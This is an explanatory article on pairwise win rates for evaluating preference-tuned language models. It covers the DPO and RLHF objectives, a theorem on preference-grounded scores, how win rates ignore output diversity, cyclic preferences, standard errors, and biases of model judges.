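# Pairwise preference win rates and what they leave out: diversity, calibration and retained general capability

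## Preference tuning and the pairwise comparison

A pairwise win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one language model's response to another's, with each tie counting as half a win. The judge can be a person or another language model. Developers report win rates mainly to show that a model has improved through preference tuning, a stage of training that uses judgments about which of two responses is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is one widely used method. A win rate summarises verdicts on individual responses. It does not measure several things that matter to users, including how varied a model's outputs are, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and how much of its earlier general ability the model keeps after tuning.

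### Responses as samples

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampler draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. A model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is a response.

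Each response a judge reads is one draw from this distribution. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two identical copies of one model. On some prompts, purely by chance, one copy will answer correctly and the other will not. An evaluator who does not know the copies are identical may need many responses to find out.

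The person running the model can also sharpen or flatten the distribution through a setting called temperature. For a temperature $T$, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are unchanged. At $T = 0.5$, two candidate tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 move to about 0.94 and 0.06, and as $T$ approaches 0 the sampler always takes the most probable token. Temperature affects win rates, so a win rate describes a model at particular sampling settings. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, compared models tuned to summarise forum posts, sampling from them at temperatures from 0 to 1. One model, tuned with reinforcement learning, did best at 0 and could fall to the level of the base model at high temperatures.

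### From base model to preference tuning

Pretraining produces a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Continuing a web page plausibly is a different task from doing what a user asks, so developers train the model further. They first use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example responses. Preference tuning then takes the SFT model and trains it further on comparisons between responses.

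InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned version of GPT-3, is the best-known early example of preference tuning. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote examples of good responses for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which used about 13,000 prompts. They then ranked several model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model, a network that gives a response a numerical score, to those rankings. Finally, the researchers trained the SFT model to score well on the reward model, using another 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

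Recent pipelines keep this order and add stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open family of models, lists supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning as successive stages. *WildTrace* (2026) gives a recipe for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model: two passes over the SFT data, one pass of DPO over the preference data, then 450 steps of reinforcement learning. A finished model's win rate reflects all of these stages, so measuring what preference tuning contributed requires comparing the model just before and just after that stage.

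### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Preference tuning uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgments like these are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, and public collections are large. They used a dialogue dataset from the AI company Anthropic that holds 170,000 conversations, each ending in a pair of responses with a label for the preferred one.

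Most preference datasets either rely on a single rater or release only the aggregated verdict, as Chen, Malladi and colleagues point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). A response that 51 of 100 people would choose can therefore look the same in the data as one that all 100 would choose.

To learn from pairs, one needs a rule that connects the quality of two responses to the chance that a rater picks the first. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking from paired comparisons. It gives every response a score $r(x, y)$, called its reward, and sets

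$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2).$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The symbol $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and gives 0.5 for zero. The probability depends only on $\Delta$, the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

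The Bradley-Terry model predicts the results of comparisons that nobody has run. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33. The model assumes that odds multiply along the chain, so the odds of A against C are 3.5, which gives a probability of 3.5/4.5, or about 0.78. This assumption can fail. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their preferences.

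### The RLHF objective and the DPO loss

RLHF uses the Bradley-Terry model to fit the reward model. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the researcher minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the reward model with its adjustable parameters $\phi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, in this case over the preference pairs. The loss falls as the reward model gives chosen responses higher scores than rejected ones. The language model then trains against the fitted reward model, with the objective

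$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

In this expression, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and the first term is the average reward of its responses. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over responses drawn from the model in training, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under that model and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ (beta) sets the penalty per unit of divergence, and a high beta keeps the model close to where it started.

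*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) gives two reasons for including the penalty. It discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful.

Optimising the objective is laborious. Text consists of discrete tokens, so one cannot simply differentiate through the sampling step, and practitioners turn to reinforcement learning, usually an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). That requires several networks at once and fresh samples throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around both. At the optimum of the objective, a response's reward equals $\beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model looks only at differences between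 rewards for one prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the language model can stand in for the reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists much lower implementation complexity and more stable training as the practical gains. Putting the new expression for the reward into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

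Here $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response $y$, with $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Training increases the quantity inside $\sigma$, called the reward margin, which measures how much more the probability of the chosen response has risen than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model.

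Beta determines how much a given change in the model's probabilities lowers the loss. Before training, the model equals the reference model, so both factors are 1, the margin is 0, and the loss on each pair is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. With beta at 0.1, the margin is about 0.14 and the loss is still 0.63, so the pair continues to push the model strongly in the same direction. With beta at 5, the same change gives a margin of about 6.9 and a loss of roughly 0.001, and the pair has almost no further influence. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one experiment, and the Olmo 3 recipe in *WildTrace* uses 5.

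The DPO loss is computed only on responses already in the dataset, not on the new ones the tuned model will generate for users. A low loss does not show that anyone would prefer the new responses, so researchers have to measure the win rate separately. Chen and colleagues describe the relationship between the loss and the win rate as unclear.

### One comparison from start to finish

*Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a language model for business use, gives a detailed example of the procedure. Cohere assembled about 800 prompts: 350 on general tasks, 150 on reasoning and 300 on code. Annotators wrote most of them from scratch to make it unlikely that competing models had been trained on them.

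For each prompt, Cohere obtained one response from Command A and one from the opponent, the model that serves as the point of comparison. An annotator saw the prompt and both responses in random order, a precaution against the known tendency of judges to favour a position. The annotator first scored each response separately from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect), could tick common types of failure, and then gave a verdict on a five-point scale: A much better, A slightly better, tie, B slightly better, B much better. On average 65 annotators contributed to one run of the 800 prompts. Cohere then merged the strong and weak preferences, so that "much better" and "slightly better" both became a plain win, and computed

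$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \times \text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{ties} + \text{losses}}.$$

If a model wins 52 of 100 comparisons, ties 16 and loses 32, and each tie counts as half a win, its win rate is (52 + 8)/100 = 60% and its opponent's is (32 + 8)/100 = 40%. The two rates always add up to 100%, so 50% means parity. Leaving ties out would give the model 52/84, or about 62%, and counting them as losses would give it 52%. Different records can produce the same win rate. For example, 20 wins and 80 ties give 60%, as do 60 wins and 40 losses.

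A win rate depends so much on the opponent that it means very little unless the opponent is named. In Cohere's results on the reasoning prompts, Command A had a win rate of 71.7% against Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, 51.4% against GPT-4o and 30.7% against GPT-4.5 Preview.

The report also compares Command A before and after one training stage. Cohere finished the model with a phase it called polishing, which began with further supervised training and then alternated between preference training on fixed data and reinforcement learning. The model's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 43.2% to 50.4% on general prompts, from 41.4% to 51.4% on reasoning and from 30.0% to 46.8% on code. Annotators clearly liked the polished model's responses better, but the gain cannot all be attributed to preference tuning because the phase also included supervised training.

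### How win rates became the usual report

The practice grew out of dissatisfaction with automatic scores. Stiennon and colleagues worked on summarisation, where the usual metric, ROUGE, measures a summary's similarity to one written by a person and had drawn criticism for tracking human judgment poorly. They instead measured how often people preferred a model's summary of a forum post to the one the original poster had written. Raters preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. When they controlled for length, the preference for their models over the human summaries fell by about 5 percentage points. Two years later Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to general instructions. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of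 the time, and they even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the large GPT-3.

Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and in 2023 researchers began using language models as judges instead. Rafailov and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare model summaries with human-written ones and reported win rates of about 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO, both at temperature 0. They also found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues studied the approach systematically in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). On MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, GPT-4's verdicts matched those of human experts more than 80% of the time. AlpacaEval made automatic comparison a routine test. *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on variants of DPO, describes it as fast, cheap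 and validated against 20,000 human annotations. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a revised version that corrects for the advantage of longer responses.

Chatbot Arena kept human judges and recruited them in large numbers. A visitor to the website types a prompt and reads answers from two models the platform picks. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how the visitor then votes with one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad) and learns the models' names only afterward. The site opened in May 2023 and had about 30,000 votes after a month. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) counted more than 240,000, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the total above 3 million. The platform converts the votes into ratings with either the Elo system used in chess or the Bradley-Terry model, which RLHF uses to score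 single responses but the platform uses to score whole models.

In 2024, Chen and colleagues called the win rate a standard evaluation for preference-tuned models. Part of its appeal was that it picked up differences that older tests missed. Zheng and colleagues observed that users strongly preferred tuned chatbots to their base models, even though the two scored nearly the same on benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They recommended a hybrid evaluation, with one set of tests for core capabilities and another for human preference.

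## What a win rate measures

Cohere's evaluation of Command A used about 800 prompts and one response per prompt from each model. A second run with new prompts, responses and annotators would have produced a slightly different win rate. Both runs would estimate the same average, taken over all the prompts, responses and annotators the evaluator could have drawn.

### The win rate as an expectation

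Let $\pi$ be the model under test, $\mu$ the opponent, $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of prompts and $J$ the judge. The verdict $v$ is 1 if the judge prefers the model's response, ½ for a tie and 0 if the judge prefers the opponent's. The win rate is then

$$W(\pi, \mu) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim J(\cdot \mid x, y, y')}\,[v].$$

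The win rate is the judge's average verdict over random draws of a prompt $x$, a response $y$ from the model, a response $y'$ from the opponent, and the verdict itself. The innermost expectation is the judge's mean verdict on a given pair, written $p(y \succ y' \mid x)$. Without ties, it is the probability that the judge prefers $y$. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expression, with this probability in place of the innermost expectation.

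The prompt distribution determines which abilities count. Two models that respond identically to every prompt in $\mathcal{D}$ have the same win rate, even if one of them has lost abilities that $\mathcal{D}$ doesn't test, such as translation or arithmetic. The win rate weights each response by its probability under the model, so a response with probability 0.001 has a weight of 0.001 in the average for its prompt. The judge sees the text but not the model's probabilities, so overconfidence lowers the win rate only if the judge notices it in the text and penalizes it. The opponent determines how hard it is to win, and the judge's standards determine which response is better. An evaluator can choose the prompts and both models freely, as *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) points out, but the preferences depend on the setting in which they are collected.

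In the formula, the two responses are independent draws. Suppose a prompt has one good answer and one bad one, and the first model gives the good answer with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.5. With independent draws, the first model wins 20% of comparisons, the second wins 30%, and the rest are ties. If both models instead sample using the same random numbers, then with a suitable sampler the second model gives the good answer whenever the first does. The first model then never wins, and the second wins 10% of comparisons. Corvelo Benz and colleagues constructed a three-model case in which this change moves the last-place model to first in the ranking by outright wins.

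Counting each tie as half a win removes the reversal in their example, where the first model then gets 45% under both independent sampling and shared randomness. A win rate calculated this way equals 50% plus half the difference between the shares of wins and losses, and that difference is the same under both schemes when answers are only good or bad. With more than two grades of quality, the schemes can disagree even when ties count as half. Corvelo Benz and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare six Llama models on 500 questions. Under independent sampling, the 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed copy of it were statistically indistinguishable in outright wins, but under shared randomness the original came out ahead.

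### Zhang and Ranganath's theorem

Many rules can turn a set of preferences into a score for a model. Zhang and Ranganath ask which of them use only the preferences. They consider any rule $\phi$ that takes a model, an opponent, a distribution of prompts and a judge's preferences, and returns one number. They call a rule grounded in the preference data if it meets two conditions, preference-consistency and prevalence-consistency.

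Preference-consistency concerns the simplest possible case, with a single prompt $x$, a model that always answers $y$ and an opponent that always answers $y'$. The score must then be

$$\phi = h\big(p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)$$

for some strictly increasing function $h$. The score need not equal the judge's preference probability, but it must rise whenever that probability rises. Without this condition, a model could earn a high score by producing only responses that the judge rejects.

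Prevalence-consistency has three parts, which specify how to combine such simple cases. It uses two nonnegative weights, $a$ and $b$, that sum to 1.

1. If the model is a mixture, $\pi = a\pi_1 + b\pi_2$, its score is $a\,\phi(\pi_1) + b\,\phi(\pi_2)$. A model that behaves like $\pi_1$ on 30% of draws and like $\pi_2$ on the other 70% gets 0.3 times the first score plus 0.7 times the second.
2. If the prompts are a mixture, say 30% coding and 70% writing, the score is the same weighted average of the scores on coding and on writing.
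3. If the opponent is a mixture of two opponents, the score is the weighted average of the scores against each.

Zhang and Ranganath justify each part by explaining what goes wrong without it. Without the first, the score weights responses differently from how often the model generates them. Without the second, it does not reflect the chosen prompts, and without the third, it does not compare the model with the chosen opponent.

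The theorem states that a rule is grounded if and only if it has the form

$$\phi = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x)}\,\big[h\big(p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big].$$

The proof uses the fact that any model is a mixture of models that each give one fixed response. The same holds for prompts and opponents, so the three parts of prevalence-consistency reduce every evaluation to cases with one prompt and two fixed responses. Preference-consistency sets the score of each case at $h(p)$, and the weighted sum of these scores is the expectation.

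When $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, the result is the ordinary win rate. Other choices of $h$ stretch some differences and compress others. One common choice is the log-odds, $h(p) = \log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, because under the Bradley-Terry model its average equals the model's average reward minus the opponent's. The choice of $h$ can change which model ranks higher. Suppose the judge prefers one model with probability 0.75 on each of two prompts, and another with probability 0.99 on the first and 0.45 on the second. The first model has the higher win rate (75% against 72%), but the second has the higher average log-odds (about 2.20 against 1.10). The theorem therefore identifies a family of scores, and preference data alone cannot settle which one to use. However, Zhang and Ranganath show that if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the models that maximise one score in the family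 maximise all of them, against every opponent.

Their heading for this result is "Win Rate is the Only Evaluation that can Matter", but their discussion adds the qualification "based on preference data alone", and the proof supports only the qualified claim. Every score outside the family either breaks one of the conditions or uses information from outside the preference data. Ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, breaks prevalence-consistency because the model may rarely produce the responses in those pairs. The DPO loss breaks it for the same reason. An arithmetic test relies on an answer key, so it is not grounded in preference data. The theorem has no bearing on whether a user needs correct arithmetic.

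### Why variety does not raise the score

The first part of prevalence-consistency, linearity in the model's distribution, is a stronger condition than its defence suggests. The defence is that responses should count in proportion to how often the model gives them, but linearity also requires each response to count separately from the others. For example, a score could be the chance that at least one of ten responses beats the opponent's, which depends only on the judge's preferences and the model's response frequencies. A model that gives a sure winner half the time and a sure loser otherwise would score 99.9% on it, but linearity requires 50%.

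No grounded score can reward a model for variety, because a grounded score must be linear. Suppose that a score added a bonus for variety to the win rate, and that the bonus was zero for a model that always gives the same response. If two such models were mixed half and half, linearity would require the mixture to score exactly the average of the two. The bonus would put it above the average, which violates linearity. A penalty for variety would violate it too, by putting the mixture below the average.

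The definition of the win rate leads to the same conclusion. Let $s(x, y)$ be the rate at which a single response $y$ beats the opponent on prompt $x$, averaged over the opponent's responses. Then

$$W(\pi, \mu) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, s(x, y).$$

A model's win rate is a sum over its possible responses, in which each response contributes its probability times its own rate of winning. No term compares two of the model's responses, so the win rate doesn't measure diversity, which depends on how those responses differ from one another.

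The same formula also implies that, for any fixed opponent, judge and set of prompts, a model can attain the highest possible win rate by giving one fixed response per prompt. For each prompt, the sum is a weighted average of the values $s(x, y)$, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Limits on length make the number of possible responses finite, so a largest value always exists, and a model reaches it by putting all its probability on a response with that value. If several responses tie for best, a model can spread its probability over them without lowering its win rate.

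Preference tuning usually stops short of this optimum because the objective also penalises distance from the reference model. Zhang and Ranganath derive the optimal model when the objective is the win rate minus beta times the KL divergence. This model multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $e^{s(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often, and they beat the opponent 75% and 70% of the time. The optimal model gives the better one about 62% of the time at a beta of 0.1, and more than 99% of the time at 0.01. Only the penalty preserves variety here, and it can't preserve more than the reference model had.

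### One story and ten stories

Suppose the prompt asks for a short story. Model A always returns the same story, while Model B returns one of ten different stories, each with probability 0.1. Every story from either model beats the same opponent's response 70% of the time. Both models therefore have a win rate of 70%, since Model B's is 10 × 0.1 × 0.7.

The effective number of outputs, meaning the number of equally common, distinct responses that would show the same variety, is 1 for A and 10 for B. More comparisons would not reveal this difference, because with independent draws whichever model is being tested has a 70% chance of winning each comparison. A user who asks once has no reason to prefer B, but one who asks for ten ideas gets ten from B and only one from A. A thousand users of A all receive the same story.

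If one of B's stories improves enough to beat the opponent 75% of the time, B's win rate rises to 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 70.5%. If B told only that story, its win rate would be 75%. A developer who selects models by win rate alone therefore gains 4.5 points by dropping nine of the ten stories, although each of the nine wins almost as often as the one that remains.

### The size of a preference

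A verdict records which response the judge preferred, but not by how much. Cohere, for example, counts both strong and slight preferences as wins in its figures. Suppose a model is slightly better than its opponent on 60 prompts out of 100 and much worse on the other 40. Its win rate is 60%, but if a slight preference scored 1 point and a strong one 2, the model would get 60 points and its opponent 80.

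The Bradley-Terry model converts the probability that judges prefer one response into a difference in reward, but this difference reflects how consistently they choose that response, not how strongly they prefer it. If every judge finds one response very slightly better, perhaps because the other contains a typo, the preference probability is 1 and the implied difference in reward is infinite. If the judges seriously disagree and split evenly, the implied difference is zero.

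### Opponents and cyclic preferences

Changing the opponent can change how models rank as well as their win rates. Tsai and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Direct Nash Optimization, an iterated relative of DPO, and compared it with two opponents on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge. The tuned model's win rate was 48.3% against GPT-4o and 74.6% against GPT-4-0613, an older version of GPT-4.

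In the same experiments, a version tuned with DPO had a win rate of 37.6% against GPT-4o, compared with 35.5% for a version trained by SFT. Against GPT-4-0613, the DPO version scored 54.1% and the SFT version 63.4%. DPO's lead of about 2 points against GPT-4o is small enough to be noise, so it does not show that DPO was better. SFT's lead of about 9 points against GPT-4-0613 is too large to dismiss as noise, and an evaluator who used only GPT-4o as the opponent would have missed it.

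Such changes of order are possible even with a perfectly consistent judge, because two models can do well on different prompts or against different kinds of response. They can also occur because a group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's are consistent. Suppose three people rank three responses from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, calls this a Condorcet cycle.

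If three models, A, B and C, each always give one of these responses, their ranking depends on which one is the opponent. C beats A in 67% of direct comparisons, but A appears better when both are compared with B, because A wins 67% of those comparisons and C wins 33%.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that such cycles are the only obstacle to representing a group's preferences with a reward model. They also prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, if at least three people rank them. The proof assumes that each person builds a ranking at random, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its quality. For three people ranking three responses of equal quality, a direct count gives a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about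 6%. A single cycle rules out a perfect reward model, but the proof doesn't establish how often cycles affect the handful of models in a comparison.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took groups of three models and counted the AlpacaEval instructions on which a language model judge's preferences among them were non-transitive. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the share ranged from 4% to 8% and was highest when the three models were of similar quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was between 21% and 23%. Some of the inconsistency came from the judges' sensitivity to the order of the two responses, but some remained on instructions where order made no difference.

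These inconsistencies largely averaged out. When GPT-4-Turbo judged every pair of 20 models in both orders, Xu and colleagues found no cycle in the overall win rates, but smaller departures from the Bradley-Terry model remained. GPT-4-Turbo, itself one of the 20 models, had a win rate of 50% against GPT-4o, which had 68% against Claude 3 Opus. From these two rates, the Bradley-Terry model predicts 68% for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the observed rate was 72%. Such departures were enough to change the rankings. Only 20% of models kept the same rank whichever of the 20 models served as the opponent.

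Their remedy is a round-robin tournament, which compares every model with every other and combines the results with a Bradley-Terry fit. With length control, it modestly raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, from 95.0% to 96.4%. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of models, though a version that pairs models of similar strength needs far fewer.

The result that one response per prompt is enough assumes a fixed opponent. When the opponent can change, cycles can make it fail. In the example with three people, any single response loses to one of the others, but a model that gives A, B and C equally often has a win rate of exactly 50% against each. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model against a competitor that is also learning. The goal is a model that no competitor can beat more than half the time. Liu and colleagues prove that every solution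 of this game mixes several responses if and only if no single response is preferred by a majority to each of the others. If most people prefer one of model B's ten stories to each of the other nine, and no other response is in contention, the solution is to tell that story every time, and the variety is lost.

### The standard error for 805 prompts

An evaluator never observes the expectation itself, only an average over a finite number of prompts. The standard error measures how far such an average typically falls from the true value. For verdicts of 0 or 1, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula, in which $\hat{W}$ is the observed win rate and $n$ the number of independent prompts:

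$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{W}(1 - \hat{W})}{n}}.$$

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate of 50% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/805} \approx 0.0176$, or 1.76 percentage points. Tsai and colleagues report the same standard error for their model's 48.3% win rate against GPT-4o. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a measured 50% is compatible with true win rates from about 46.5% to 53.5%.

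Ties reduce the standard error because a tie counts as ½, which is closer to the average. Over 805 prompts, a 60% win rate has a standard error of 1.7 points if it comes from 60% wins and 40% losses, but 0.7 points if it comes from 20% wins and 80% ties.

Developers usually want to compare two models that have each been compared with the same baseline. Treating the two win rates as independent gives their difference a standard error of $\sqrt{1.76^2 + 1.76^2} \approx 2.5$ points, so an observed gap must reach about 4.9 points to be significant at the 5% level. A true gap of 4.9 points would pass this test only half the time. The true gap has to be about 7 points for the test to detect it in 80% of evaluations.

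Treating the win rates as independent wastes information, because both models answered the same prompts. Some prompts are easy to win and others are hard, and the two models tend to succeed on the same ones. A paired analysis takes the difference between the two verdicts on each prompt and computes the standard error of those differences. In terms of variances, with $v_A$ and $v_B$ as the verdicts for the two models,

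$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v_A) + \mathrm{Var}(v_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(v_A, v_B)}{n}}.$$

The covariance is positive when the models tend to win on the same prompts, and subtracting it makes the error smaller. Suppose there are no ties and the two models receive the same verdict on 80% of the prompts. The standard error of the gap is then about 1.6 points instead of 2.5. A measured gap of 4 points becomes significant, which it would not be in an unpaired test. The true gap that an evaluator can detect 80% of the time falls from 7 points to about 4.4. The paired analysis requires the individual verdicts but no extra data. Miller calls the reduction "free", and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends paired comparison in general.

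Chance affects a win rate more when it is measured on fewer prompts. When Cohere polished Command A, its win rate against GPT-4o rose by 7.2 points on 350 general prompts and by 16.8 points on 300 coding prompts. If we treat the win rates before and after polishing as independent and ignore ties, the gain is just under two standard errors on general prompts and more than four on coding prompts. Both simplifications probably overstate the noise.

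Repeated sampling can reduce the error without new prompts. Miller separates the variance into one part from the choice of prompts and another from randomness in the responses. If the true chance of winning is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, two independent comparisons per prompt reduce the variance by a third, and four reduce it by half. He advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the variance, because that changes the model being evaluated. Related prompts, such as one question in several languages, carry less information than the same number of unrelated prompts, so the simple formula underestimates the error.

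None of these formulas covers every source of uncertainty. Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and they warn that another training run could shift the results by an unknown amount. The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions also add variation. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that standard errors that leave out this variation were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones in two applications, safety and political ideology. Adding prompts makes the problem worse because it narrows the interval around the value that one judge would give. If other judges would give a different value, the narrower interval is less likely to contain the average across judges. On data from Chatbot Arena, Messing found that uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number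 of comparisons grew.

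## How judges, opponents and prompts shape a win rate

Model judges agree with people often enough to make automatic win rates informative, and they agree most closely on the ranking of whole leaderboards. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* ranked 38 models by length-controlled win rate and compared that ranking with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. The Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.98, so a model's two ranks typically differed by about two places. Raw win rates gave a correlation of 0.94, or a typical difference of about four places.

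The improvement in correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 had a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual threshold for significance. The AlpacaEval leaderboard also covered a wide range of ability, with length-controlled win rates from about 2% to 50%, and models that far apart are easy to rank. Developers more often compare two versions of one model, and a high correlation over the whole range is weak evidence that the benchmark ranks such close pairs correctly.

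### Changing the judge or the opponent

The correlation of 0.98 was measured with AlpacaEval's default judge and opponent, both versions of GPT-4 Turbo. Changing either one changes the verdicts and requires refitting the length adjustment. Tsai and colleagues changed both, and they warn that the correlation has not been established for their protocol.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* includes a small test with three judges. Each row below gives one judge's win rates for four models against GPT-4 Turbo.

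| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

All three judges rank the models in the same order, but the win rates vary widely. Mistral Large scores 28% with one judge and 46% with another, so a reader can't interpret a win rate without knowing which judge produced it.

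The table also gives evidence about self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own responses. Claude 3 Opus gave itself 43.3%, about three points more than GPT-4 Turbo gave it, yet it preferred GPT-4 Turbo's responses to its own. Mistral Large gave itself the highest score it got from any judge, but it also scored every model in the table generously. Self-preference was too weak here to change the order of models this far apart, but it could decide a comparison between two close ones.

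A judge can also favour models that learned from its outputs. In the main experiments by Tsai and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote the example answers, rated the candidate responses for training, judged the final comparisons and served as one of the two opponents. They cite other research in which this favouritism averaged about 24% when the judge had also generated the training data and 3% to 9% when the judge and the generator only belonged to the same family. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the candidates in place of GPT-4o, the tuned Llama model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose by 8.4 points instead of 13.6. GPT-4o may have rated the candidates more accurately, or it may have later favoured responses that resembled its own. Because GPT-4o judged both versions, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

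### Position and disagreement

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour the response in a particular position, such as first. AlpacaEval randomises the order so that the bias doesn't favour either model, but the bias still pulls win rates towards 50%. Suppose a judge picks the first response on 20% of prompts regardless of quality, and judges the rest on quality, preferring the model's response on 70% of them. With random order, the model wins on average half of the first group, so its measured win rate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 70% = 66%.

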